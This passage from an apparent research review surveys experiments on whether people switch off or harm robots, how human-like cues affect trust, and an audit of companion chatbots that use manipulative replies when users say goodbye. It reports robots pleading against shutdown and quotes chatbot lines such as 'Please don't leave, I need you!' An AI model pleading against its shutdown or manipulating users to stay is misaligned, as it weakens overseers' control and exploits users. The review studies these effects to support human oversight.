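In the 2018 experiment, the experimenter offered participants the choice of switching Nao off or leaving it on, but several press accounts treated this offer as an order. Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot*, which relays a report by The Verge, reports that the scientists asked participants to turn the robot off and describes those who heard it plead as "likely to refuse", though 70% of them switched it off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* likewise describes the 13 people who left it on as having "refused to comply altogether", although leaving it on was one of the two choices they were given.

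The same article also gets the 2007 experiment wrong, in the opposite direction. It says an observing scientist forced all the participants to turn the iCat off, but they were alone in a room with the robot, and nobody pressed them after the single instruction. IEEE Spectrum reported this part correctly. The error matters because the result would be unremarkable if the participants had been forced. They could have left the robot on and believed they were erasing it for good, yet all of them switched it off.

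A World Economic Forum article (2018) reports that people were more likely to leave Nao on when it had not been sociable beforehand, and suggests that humans may be largely immune to manipulation by robots if they are somewhat prepared for it. Horstmann and colleagues found no significant effect of sociability on that choice. The article also says that the robot's objection tripled people's hesitation, but across all participants it only about doubled it. The average wait before switching Nao off rose from 4.3 to 14.4 seconds after a businesslike conversation, but only from 5.1 to 6.2 seconds after a friendly one.

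When the robot protested, people who already knew it as talkative and emotional switched it off sooner than the others did. These waiting times may be the source of the idea that preparation helps people resist a robot's protests. But they cover only people who pressed the button, so they don't show that fewer prepared people gave in and left the robot on.

Researchers sometimes overstate the findings too. Most participants in the Nao experiment turned the robot off when it protested, but Oberlender and Erel summarise the experiment as showing that they tended to see the robot as more human-like and kept it on. Horstmann and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on how human-like the robot seemed, but analysed only the part about how likeable it was.

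### Who hesitates and who leaves the robot on

People's attitudes toward robots before the experiment help explain why the same plea affects only some of them. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot". Those with strongly negative attitudes took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it objected, while those with milder views took longer when it did.

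Horstmann and colleagues report a similar pattern for enthusiasm about technology, with the robot's objection delaying enthusiasts but not others. This result is weaker because the difference in the objection's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The researchers suggest that enthusiasts were fascinated and waited to see what the robot would do next. If so, some of the hesitation was curiosity, which would wear off once the robot had repeated itself several times.

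In the Hungarian experiment, Őrsi and colleagues also found that students with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave Nao on. They measured these attitudes before the students met the robot, so meeting it cannot have produced them. But people who like robots may also differ from others in ways that affect the choice. They may be more playful, for example, or more willing to ignore an experimenter.

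Őrsi and colleagues also report that discomfort and tension made students more likely to grant the robot's request. This finding is harder to interpret because the students filled in the questionnaire about these feelings after deciding. One of the four statements measuring tension was "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off", and another was about the difficulty of choosing between the robot and the experimenter. A student who had left the robot on against instructions would naturally agree with both, so the answers may partly reflect the decision instead of the feelings that led to it.

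People's beliefs about the mind may also affect whether they switch a robot off. Spatola (2019), in *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, compared people who think the mind is separate from the body with people who think it is produced by processes that a machine could in principle carry out. According to the summary by Őrsi and colleagues, the first group had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more likely to turn one off when it protested. This fits the theory that people sympathise with robots when they attribute minds to them, since someone who thinks that no machine could have a mind has less reason to feel sorry for one. However, religious belief is closely tied to these views and could affect the decision in other ways.

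These findings give some reason to doubt that the people who run an organisation's AI systems would find it easier than others to switch them off. People who choose to work with such systems probably like technology more than average, and in these experiments people who liked robots more tended to hesitate more and comply more. Most of the students in the 2018 experiment were taking technical degrees. However, none of the Hungarian students had met a humanoid robot before, whereas professionals' attitudes come from long experience of what their machines do.

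### How the machine behaves as it stops

Oberlender and Erel changed what people saw after they pressed the switch, whereas in the iCat and Nao experiments the robot spoke before the shutdown. They used a Cyton Gamma 1500, an industrial arm with seven joints and no face or voice. An animator and a specialist in human-robot interaction designed its movements, which included leaning towards the participant and nodding as a greeting, and scanning the screws the participant was sorting.

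Afterwards, the researcher asked the participant to press the power switch "to prevent overheating". The arm then either went limp at once or folded inwards, joint by joint, before its motors stopped.

Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm suddenly collapse gave negative descriptions, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw it fold. Most of the negative descriptions had to do with death. The groups were small, but the 95% confidence interval for the 70-percentage-point difference runs from about 48 to 92. One student who saw the collapse said that "it was a bit aggressive" and that the robot looked helpless. Another, who saw the arm fold, said the movement "calmed me down". Eighteen of the 20 who saw the collapse thought the movement needed changing, and some proposed a slow fold much like the one the other group saw.

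The experiment shows that switching off a robot arm can look like a death or like falling asleep, depending on a few seconds of movement. It is less clear how far this applies to other machines. The designers based the fold on a gesture that earlier research had found people recognise as falling asleep, so the students could be expected to recognise it too. Every student had also seen the arm spend two minutes nodding and appearing to watch them, so the experiment cannot show whether an arm that had only carried out a task would have seemed to die when its power was cut.

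The interviews may also have exaggerated the response. The students had to describe their experience to a researcher, and may have felt they should say more than that the motors stopped. Oberlender and Erel acknowledge that the students may have tried to give useful answers, even though they had been told that every answer was valuable. The interviews took place straight after the shutdown, so the findings don't show whether the unpleasant feeling lasted.

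Oberlender and Erel recommend that designers plan the shutdown movement as carefully as the rest of a robot's behaviour. This could help with routine shutdowns, because someone who finds the collapse upsetting may put off switching the robot off again. But the students rated the folding arm as more lifelike, more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05 on a five-point scale) and slightly more likeable (3.84 against 3.49) than the collapsing one. If perceived intelligence makes people hesitate, as Bartneck and colleagues found, seeing the arm fold might make them slower to switch the robot off next time. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to switch the same robot off repeatedly and record how long they took each time.

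In the iCat experiment, the robot's voice faded as participants turned the dial, so they heard the effect of their action while they could still reverse it. A designer who wanted people to switch a machine off without wavering would instead silence the voice as soon as anyone touched the switch. Having a robot fold slowly as it shuts down has another drawback, because it keeps moving for a few seconds after someone has told it to stop. A robot arm that has trapped a person's hand would have to stop immediately, however the stop looked.

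### Nothing at stake

Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on in any of these experiments. The students in Hungary, for example, received the same payment whether or not they followed the instruction. Overheating gave Oberlender and Erel's participants a practical reason to act, but the researchers did not study refusal or delay. The results therefore show that a robot's objection can change people's decisions when they have little reason to switch it off, but not how much risk or expense an objection could outweigh.

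Novelty probably increased the effects. Most participants had never switched off a humanoid robot, and none had any reason to expect one to object. Horstmann and colleagues propose comparing people who switch a robot off after every interaction with people whose robot shuts itself down. They also suggest timing how long people take to switch off an ordinary device. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the 4.7 seconds people took to switch off a silent Nao was social hesitation and how much was time spent finding the button. In that experiment, 35 participants needed more than one attempt to find and work the button.

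All the participants also knew that they were in a study. Horstmann and colleagues told theirs that the experimenter could not see or hear them during the tasks, but there were cameras in the room. Some participants may have suspected that the plea was the real test and left the robot on to look kind. Others may have assumed that anything the experimenter had set up must be safe, which would have made them more willing to switch it off.

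Using hidden operators ensured that every participant heard the same words at the right moment, but it also meant that the robots did not respond to what people said. If a participant told Nao that it would be back on in an hour, Nao would not have accepted the reassurance or argued, though a current chatbot could do either. The experiments therefore measured how people react to one scripted line. They do not show how many people would still switch off a system that kept answering their reasons for doing so.

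## Experiments in which people harm or confine robots

Switching a robot off normally leaves it undamaged. In other experiments, researchers asked people to do something worse, such as giving a robot electric shocks, shaking it or hitting it with a hammer. In one study, children watched an adult shut a robot in a closet. Most of the adults given a direct instruction followed it, including many who said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to.

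### Shocks and hammers

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Milgram had told participants to teach word pairs to a "student" and punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock than the last. The student was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain. In the version Bartneck and colleagues copied, 40% of Milgram's participants went all the way to 450 volts.

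In the robot version, 20 students and employees of a Dutch university taught the robot 20 word combinations and gave it shocks, each 15 volts stronger than the last. The robot could show emotions on its face, shook its arms harder as the voltage rose, and protested with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 went on to 450 volts.

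Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing people, and that the media equation therefore has limits. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the two groups differed in more than whether the victim was a robot or a person. Milgram ran his experiments decades earlier in the United States. The Dutch participants had also heard that the robot's learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity, so the shocks may have seemed like part of its training. With only 20 participants, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17%.

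Seeing the victim may still make a difference. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a version by Mel Slater and colleagues in which the victim was a character in virtual reality. Of the 23 participants who could see the character, 17 gave the highest shock, compared with all of those who couldn't see it.

Because nobody had refused to shock the robot, the Dutch researchers looked for a more drastic act. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) asked 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. Each student first spent three minutes guiding the robot with a flashlight. The "smart" robot followed the light easily, while the "stupid" one had its light sensor turned down so far that it moved more or less at random. A computer then declared every robot not intelligent enough, and the experimenter told each student to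 kill the robot immediately, before it could pass its "genes" to the next generation.

All 25 students damaged their robots. They hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times (p = 0.045). It is hard to tell whether fewer hits meant more restraint, because the students had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out. Someone who felt sorry for the robot might hit it once, hard, to end it quickly, or start with light blows to limit the damage. The researchers saw both on video. They also found no significant difference in damage between the smart and stupid robots. Hesitation time would have been easier to interpret, but they couldn't measure it because a camera fault left most of the recordings without sound.

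### Complying against one's wishes

Few people refused in these experiments, but some showed signs of discomfort. In the hammer videos that could be analysed, almost all the students giggled or laughed as they destroyed the robot. Bartneck and colleagues compare this with the nervous laughter of Milgram's participants. One student called the task "inhumane", and another said the robot was innocent.

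The interviews by Riddoch and Cross give a better idea of how common such reluctance is. The participants, aged 18 to 83, first spent about ten minutes with Pepper, which performed short mimes and asked what to put on a shopping list. All but three of the 65 agreed when the experimenter asked them to hit it hard on the head once with a mallet. Yet 37 said they had not wanted to do it but believed it was an essential part of the experiment. Counting only refusals would suggest that about 5% of participants were unwilling, when more than half were, according to the interviews.

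Some people also planned to comply only partly. Twenty talked of giving Pepper a "light tap", although the experimenter had asked for a hard hit. An operator told by a supervisor to stop a system could similarly restrict it instead, and a record of who obeyed and who refused might miss this.

People gave several reasons for not wanting to hit Pepper. Sixteen felt some connection with it, and nine of them mentioned the shopping-list conversation. Nine saw an imbalance of power and compared the act to hitting a child, a pet or a puppy. Five said the robot had done nothing to deserve it. More people anthropomorphized Pepper than felt attached to it, with 33 describing it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain.

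Seven other people said they had thought or felt nothing, and five were excited by the chance to smash something that was supposed to be shatterproof. Riddoch and Cross compared the ten people who spoke of a bond or friendship with the other 55, and found no significant differences in empathy, attitudes towards robots or general tendency to anthropomorphise. With only ten people in one group, they could have missed small or moderate differences.

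### When nobody insists

People seem more willing to spare a robot when they have an acceptable alternative. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa in which participants had to do less of a boring task the longer they shook a robot. Most people readily shook a silent robot, but they chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. They also felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that appeared distressed.

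Wieringa's participants made a small sacrifice to avoid upsetting the robot, whereas people in the shock experiment ignored a robot's pleas while an experimenter urged them on. This suggests that pressure from a person can outweigh a robot's distress, although the experiments differed in many other ways. The university's article gives no sample sizes or percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

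Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied what children thought of an adult's treatment of a robot. Ninety children, aged 9, 12 or 15, each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Robovie showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. A second experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected, saying that this was unfair and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter led it in by the arm.

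In interviews straight afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said the same about a person in a similar situation and none objected to putting away a broom. The 15-year-olds were the least likely to object to Robovie's treatment (37%, compared with 57% of 9-year-olds and 70% of 12-year-olds). Robovie's behaviour seems to have persuaded many of the children that it deserved better treatment than an ordinary object.

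The children rarely voiced their disapproval. During the argument, 58% looked towards the first experimenter, but only about 4% said anything. Nobody had asked for their opinion or given them any power over what happened, so their silence doesn't show that they would have put Robovie in the closet themselves. Many also accepted other kinds of human control over Robovie. Only 14% said a person could not own it, and 11% said a person could not sell it.

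### A toy with a past

A human-like cue can make people hesitate to harm a robot even if the cue does not come from the robot. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to strike a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. Some first read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and had red as his favourite colour. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. In each group, about half saw the toy moving and half saw it still.

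People waited 3.5 seconds on average before striking the toy when they had read no story, 5.4 seconds when a story named it Frank, and 6.1 seconds when a story gave it a past but no name. The name therefore had no detectable effect beyond that of a story without one. Whether the toy moved made no overall difference, and the stories had a clear effect only when it was still.

| Average hesitation time | With a story | Without a story |
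|---|---|---|
| Moving toy | 5.1 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Still toy | 6.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

Darling and colleagues suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its personality or adventures. Some participants also disliked insects, which could have made them react differently to a scuttling toy.

The evidence for the stories' overall effect is fairly weak, because each comparison only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. The result for the still toy is stronger (p < 0.004), but the researchers singled it out after seeing the data. They also counted any refusal as one second longer than the longest measured wait, so the averages combine delay with refusal. People who had read a story had more to think about than people who had read nothing, which could have slowed them down. A group that read a dull text about the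 toy's battery would have helped to rule this out.

### Whether people were protecting property or pleasing the experimenter

A person who hesitates to smash a robot may just be worried about breaking something expensive. Bartneck and colleagues raise this problem about their own hammer study, since a robot that seems cleverer may also seem to cost more. They reply that someone asked to kill a horse would think about the ethics before the money. This reply assumes that people saw the robot as something like a living creature, which the experiment was supposed to test.

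Worry about cost was common in the mallet study. Twenty-five people mentioned the expense, even though the experimenter had said that Pepper was shatterproof and would break in a way that was easy to repair. Three were unsure whether they would have to pay. Thirty disliked destroying property in general, and one compared it to smashing a toaster that engineers had worked hard to perfect. But everyone who worried about the cost still agreed to hit the robot, so cost may have made people hesitate without being enough to make them refuse.

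Darling and colleagues ran a better test, using a cheap toy and measuring participants' empathic concern, a general tendency to feel compassion for others. People who scored high on it hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. The toy's price alone does not obviously explain why more compassionate people hesitated longer.

They might, however, have been more worried about upsetting the experimenter. If so, empathic concern should have predicted hesitation whether or not people had read a story. Among those who saw a still toy, the correlation between empathic concern and hesitation was 0.37 with a story and slightly negative (−0.12) without one. This fits sympathy for the toy better than concern for the experimenter. It also makes reading time a less likely explanation, unless compassionate people think longer about whatever they read. The samples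 were small, though, and the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p < 0.044).

The closet study avoids the problem of cost in a different way, because putting a robot in a closet doesn't damage it. Kahn and colleagues point out that children in earlier research who objected to throwing away a robot dog might only have thought it wasteful. Children who disapproved of putting the robot in the closet also had to criticise something an adult had just done, so a wish to please adults should have made them less likely to object. But a 50-minute interview about the robot's feelings and rights could have encouraged them to take its complaints seriously.

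Wieringa's comparison between a silent and a distressed robot is less conclusive on this point, because a robot that whimpers when someone shakes it may seem to be in pain or about to break.

Obedience explains why so many people in these studies went ahead with something they disliked. But an instruction to harm a robot can also make people hesitate because they doubt the experimenter's intentions, rather than out of concern for the robot's feelings. In the mallet study, six people wondered whether the instruction was a joke and watched the experimenter for clues, four thought it might be a test of their own morality, and three remembered Milgram's experiments. The best protection against this is to compare groups who receive the same instruction, as Darling and colleagues did, because suspicion should slow both groups about equally.

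### What carries over to shutdown

These experiments suggest that an operator may be upset about shutting down an AI system and still do it. People who agreed to hit a robot they had grown fond of would probably also press a button if someone in charge told them to, as everyone did in the iCat experiment. Their distress could still matter later if it led them to avoid such tasks or leave the job, but none of these researchers followed participants long enough to find out.

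Sympathy is likely to be weaker when the act is less violent. Eighteen people in the mallet study noticed how heavy the mallet was, and several felt they would be attacking something that couldn't fight back. Shutting down a system requires no violence, and the operator can usually restart it. Harm may also make the victim seem more human. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* discusses a "harm-made mind effect", in which people think a victim has more of a mind because someone has harmed it. A routine shutdown should have less of this effect, unless the operator sees it as a kind of killing.

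Concern about waste would also matter less in a decision to pause a faulty robot. Nineteen people thought hitting Pepper was wasteful or unnecessary, which is a sensible objection to destroying a working robot.

None of the robots in these experiments was dangerous, although two cover stories suggested a protective purpose. The students with hammers were told that they were keeping a poor design from spreading, and the script for the mallet study included a remark that people might one day have to disable a malfunctioning robot. Two people in the mallet study said they had agreed partly to make sure such robots were safe for people's homes.

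The pressure in the laboratory also came only from an experimenter who wanted the robot harmed, so obedience worked against sympathy. One participant said the setting made all the difference and that they would have refused if the experimenter had asked them to hit her own robot at home. In a workplace, a manager may want a profitable system to keep running, and an operator who feels sorry for the system would then have two reasons to leave it on.

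## Experiments that change the face, the voice or the wording

The iCat and Nao robots in the switching-off experiments combined a body, a voice and a way of talking, so it is hard to tell which feature made people hesitate. Other researchers have changed one feature, or a few together, and kept the rest of the system the same. Most measured trust, blame or time spent in conversation, not whether people would shut the system down.

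### Faces and bodies

Giving a machine a more human body doesn't seem to have one consistent effect. *Understanding Anthropomorphism in Service Provision* (2021), a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), examined whether human-like design makes customers more willing to use a service robot. The effect depended on the robot's gender and on the type of service, such as whether the robot handled customers' belongings or engaged their minds, as a teacher or entertainer does. Willingness to use a robot is also a poor guide to whether people would shut it down. A hotel guest might enjoy checking in with a humanoid receptionist and still have no qualms about switching it off at night.

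People might even find very human-like robots easier to switch off. According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human, and people may feel less sympathy for something that disturbs them. In *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled studies that used the Godspeed scales, a set of questionnaires about people's impressions of robots, but they could not draw conclusions about the uncanny valley effect because few of the studies had used highly human-like robots. The switching-off experiments have the same gap, because they used the Nao and the iCat, which are easy to tell apart from a person.

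Companies are more likely to give a chatbot an animated face than a body. Experiments with talking avatars usually add a voice too, so the effect of the face is hard to isolate. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, some participants talked with the avatar of an unnamed woman, while others typed to a chatbot with a similarly ordinary persona. Other groups talked with avatars of Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or a beluga whale that described its changing Arctic home. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot does not separate the effects of her face, her synthetic voice and the spoken conversation.

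*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that could separate the effect of a face from the effect of a voice. It animates a two- or three-dimensional avatar using the sound from a commercial voice assistant, so an experimenter can add a face without changing the voice service. The paper argues that researchers still need to test what a visible body adds to a voice.

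### Voices

A voice may do more than a face to make words seem to come from a mind. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (Schroeder and Epley, 2016), people who heard a text spoken aloud were more likely to think a human had created it than people who read it. Watching a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the text did not have this effect, and neither did hearing a voice without natural changes in pace and intonation.

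The finding about intonation suggests that experiments with the flat synthetic voices of older robots could understate the effect of current voice assistants. But Schroeder and Epley asked people to guess whether words came from a human or a computer, and an operator already knows that the system is a computer. A voice would have to affect a shutdown decision in some other way, such as by making the machine seem frightened or competent.

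Making conversation with a chatbot more human-like doesn't necessarily change people's social lives either. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* cites a four-week randomised trial that compared text chat with two voice modes. The trial found no significant effect of mode on how lonely people felt or how much they socialised with others. The mode could still affect attachment, because someone could become fond of a chatbot's voice without feeling more or less lonely.

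### A self-driving car called Iris

Driving is a better setting than a puzzle game for studying the trust route, because a driver who trusts a car too much can get hurt. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The third group had the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered almost the same script. Both self-driving groups therefore heard a person say much the same words, but only the third group heard them as coming from the car.

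Participants rated the car after driving for about six minutes. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had made unavoidable. The researchers recorded each participant's heart rate, and students rated how startled the participants looked on video.

People thought Iris was better able to think and to sense its surroundings than the unnamed car, and they were calmer with Iris when the crash happened. Their answers to questions about trust, such as how willing they were to give up control to the car, did not differ significantly between the two cars (p = 0.14), but a measure that combined answers and physical reactions showed more trust in Iris (p = 0.02). The evidence that the human-like features increased trust therefore depends heavily on how people's bodies reacted to a crash. A friendly voice might calm someone without changing their opinion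 of the car's driving.

Waytz and colleagues also report a statistical link between how much people trusted the car and how much of a mind they attributed to it. This analysis included people who drove the ordinary car, so part of the link may come from the difference between driving and being driven.

Participants blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed self-driving car. The blame score combined how responsible they held the car, its designers and its manufacturer with how strongly they felt each should be punished. One question was whether the car should be destroyed. This is the closest the experiment came to asking about shutdown, but the researchers report only the combined score.

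Waytz and colleagues caution that their result depends on the other driver being clearly at fault. A car that seems to think might get more blame than an ordinary machine if it caused the crash, since people in the mind perception survey tended to think that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for wrongdoing.

Waytz and colleagues also define trust narrowly, as confidence that a machine will do its job well, whatever the job is. They expect people to find a "warbot" more lethal and sinister if it seems able to think and plan than if it seems to follow instructions mindlessly. On this view, a human-like voice would reassure an operator who thinks an agent is doing what it should, but could alarm one who suspects it of sabotage.

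Participants controlled the self-driving features with buttons on the steering wheel. The experiment did not measure how soon they took back control. Measuring this could have tested a real decision to stop an automated system.

A larger online experiment measured perceived risk, which is closer to what an operator must judge. Its 1,256 participants used a financial decision-support system with different human-like designs. Overall, these designs reduced perceived risk indirectly, by increasing trust. But people who knew little about finance saw less risk when the system seemed more human, while those who knew a lot saw more. If the same is true of operators, a human-like system would mislead inexperienced staff most and could make experts more cautious.

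### Advisers that get worse

Operators usually consider stopping a system after it has made mistakes, so how quickly trust falls may matter more than how high it was at first. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, an effect the paper calls trust resilience.

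Perhaps people expect and forgive mistakes from other people, but expect machines to be right. When the researchers gave the advisers human-like ways of repairing trust after a mistake, the differences between them largely disappeared. A plain-looking system might therefore keep an operator's trust just by responding to its errors as a person would.

An invented example shows how trust resilience could delay a shutdown. Suppose an operator's trust in a system starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the operator stops the system once trust falls below 50. If each mistake by a plain system lowers trust by 10 points, the operator stops it after the fifth mistake. If each mistake by a human-like system lowers trust by only 6 points, the operator stops it after the seventh. Two extra mistakes might not matter in a system that drafts emails, but they could be disastrous in one that manages a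 hospital's drug orders. Patience can also be sensible, since an operator who loses trust too quickly may stop a useful system over harmless errors.

A later experiment casts doubt on the original finding. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from four advisers: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Participants first guessed alone, then saw an adviser's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The advisers' reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Trust fell differently across the advisers, but the researchers found little evidence of trust resilience for any of them.

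This replication has limits too. Each participant dealt with all four advisers, so the failures of one may have made people suspicious of the others. The 96 words were also split across four advisers and four levels of reliability, which left only about six for each combination and makes small differences hard to detect. Together, the two results leave it uncertain whether a human-like manner helps a failing system keep people's trust.

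Even a reliable effect on trust would not directly imply an effect on shutdown decisions. Someone who distrusts an AI adviser can ignore its advice and leave it running. But an AI agent acts without waiting for approval, so an operator who distrusts it may have to shut it down.

### Replies to a goodbye

The best evidence about wording comes from companion apps, where a chatbot can respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often users say goodbye. Users did so in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. They were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

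The researchers then tested how six apps respond to a farewell. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies (374 of 1,000) used at least one manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies, which lowers the rate across all six to 31.2%.

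The audit cannot show whether companies intended these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model trained on human conversation could produce a clingy goodbye without being designed to. But the large differences between apps suggest that designers can influence how often these replies occur.

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. Each participant then had to say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and a button for ending the conversation appeared. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

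| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, kind goodbye | 15.9 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving already | 43.1 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user had not given an answer | 55.1 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63.3 seconds | 1.6 |
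| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold, but the time people stayed rose about sixfold at most. The number of messages rose much more.

The chatbot's most direct plea, that Jessie needed the user, had the smallest effect. People who read it stayed about 26 seconds longer on average than those who got an ordinary goodbye (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 40 seconds). The most effective reply contained no plea but made people curious about what Jessie wanted to say. A message with no emotional content, such as a notice that one item remained to be read, might have made them stay for similar reasons. The ordinary goodbye was also warm and human-like, so the experiment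 compared human-like messages with each other rather than with plain wording.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how much guilt, anger, curiosity and interest in continuing they had felt when they read the reply. Guilt did not explain why people stayed longer or wrote more. This is evidence against sympathy as the explanation in this setting, although the researchers had expected little guilt after a single short conversation.

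Politeness and anger both contributed to people continuing the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 42.8% of them, the participant answered politely, for instance by reassuring the chatbot or offering to talk later. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving. These people still intended to leave, but they took the time to finish the conversation as they might have with a person. The media equation predicts this kind of delay.

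Anger led people to write more but did not keep them in the conversation longer. Some participants told Jessie off and left. About 15% of the conversations that the researchers read contained a negative reaction. The share was highest, about a third, when Jessie refused to let the user go. One participant who had read that Jessie existed only for them wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

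In the Nao experiment, the robot's expression of fear persuaded some people to leave it on, but a needy chatbot can also drive people away. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a brief exchange with a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 70.0 after the plea that the chatbot needed the user, and 43.0 after the "one more thing" reply. The difference between the neutral goodbye and the "one more thing" reply was not significant. The plea may therefore keep someone in a conversation longer but make them more willing to abandon the app later. However, these participants only read the exchange and had no relationship with the chatbot.

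A third experiment, with 1,160 adults, tested whether people need time to get to know the chatbot before such tactics work. The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting just as effectively after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. But both conversations are too short for people to become attached to the chatbot, and a reply that works by making people curious is the least likely to depend on attachment. A plea from a companion chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year could have a much larger effect.

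Ending a chat differs from shutting down an AI system. Jessie would have kept working after a participant left, and the participant could have lost only the rest of the conversation. Nobody had to decide whether Jessie was dangerous. The chat also ended after ten extra minutes, so the experiment could measure how long participants delayed leaving but not whether they would refuse to leave.

### Comparing the cues

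Researchers often express the strength of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much scores vary within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Change | Outcome | Effect (d) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, gender and voice for a self-driving car | The car seems more able to think and sense | 0.65 | Waytz and colleagues |
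| The same | Calmer reaction to a crash | 0.68 | Waytz and colleagues |
| The same | Less blame for the crash | 0.44 | Waytz and colleagues |
| "One more thing" in reply to a goodbye | Longer time before leaving | 1.02 | De Freitas and colleagues |
| "I need you" in reply to a goodbye | Longer time before leaving | 0.38 | De Freitas and colleagues |
| The same | Stronger intention to stop using the app | 0.80 | De Freitas and colleagues |

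The figures show that changing a single sentence can make a large difference to how long people stay, and that a plea can have opposite effects on what people do now and what they intend to do later. A study that measures only one outcome could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether a cue makes a system harder to stop. The figures do not show that wording matters more than a voice, because the outcomes are so different.

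What a robot says is the only human-like cue that researchers have varied and clearly linked to a real choice about switching it off. The evidence comes from the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, in which a Nao robot objected to being switched off. The silent robot used for comparison lacked both the voice and the words of the objection, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The experiments that changed a face or a voice did not offer participants a shutdown choice with consequences, so they provide no direct evidence that either cue makes people less likely to stop a system.

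A direct test would use one AI agent that develops the same fault for everyone. The experimenter would randomly assign participants to see the agent's messages as text, hear them in a human-like voice, or hear the same voice from an animated face. Participants would estimate the risk and then decide whether to stop the agent. They would lose part of their payment if they left it running and it did damage. There would also have to be a penalty for stopping it unnecessarily, or everyone could stop it regardless of the risk.

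Such an experiment would need more participants than most of the robot experiments had. If 90% of people stopped the text version and 80% stopped the version with a voice, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require about 600 participants, roughly half as many as De Freitas and colleagues recruited for each of their chatbot experiments.

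## What people say in surveys and hypothetical cases

Surveys and written scenarios have reached far more people than the switching-off experiments, and they can cover machines that nobody has built. Researchers have used them to ask whether AI systems have minds and how people should treat these systems. Most of the questions are about damaging, reprogramming or banning AI systems, not switching off one that is already running.

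### An assistant that acts alone or feels

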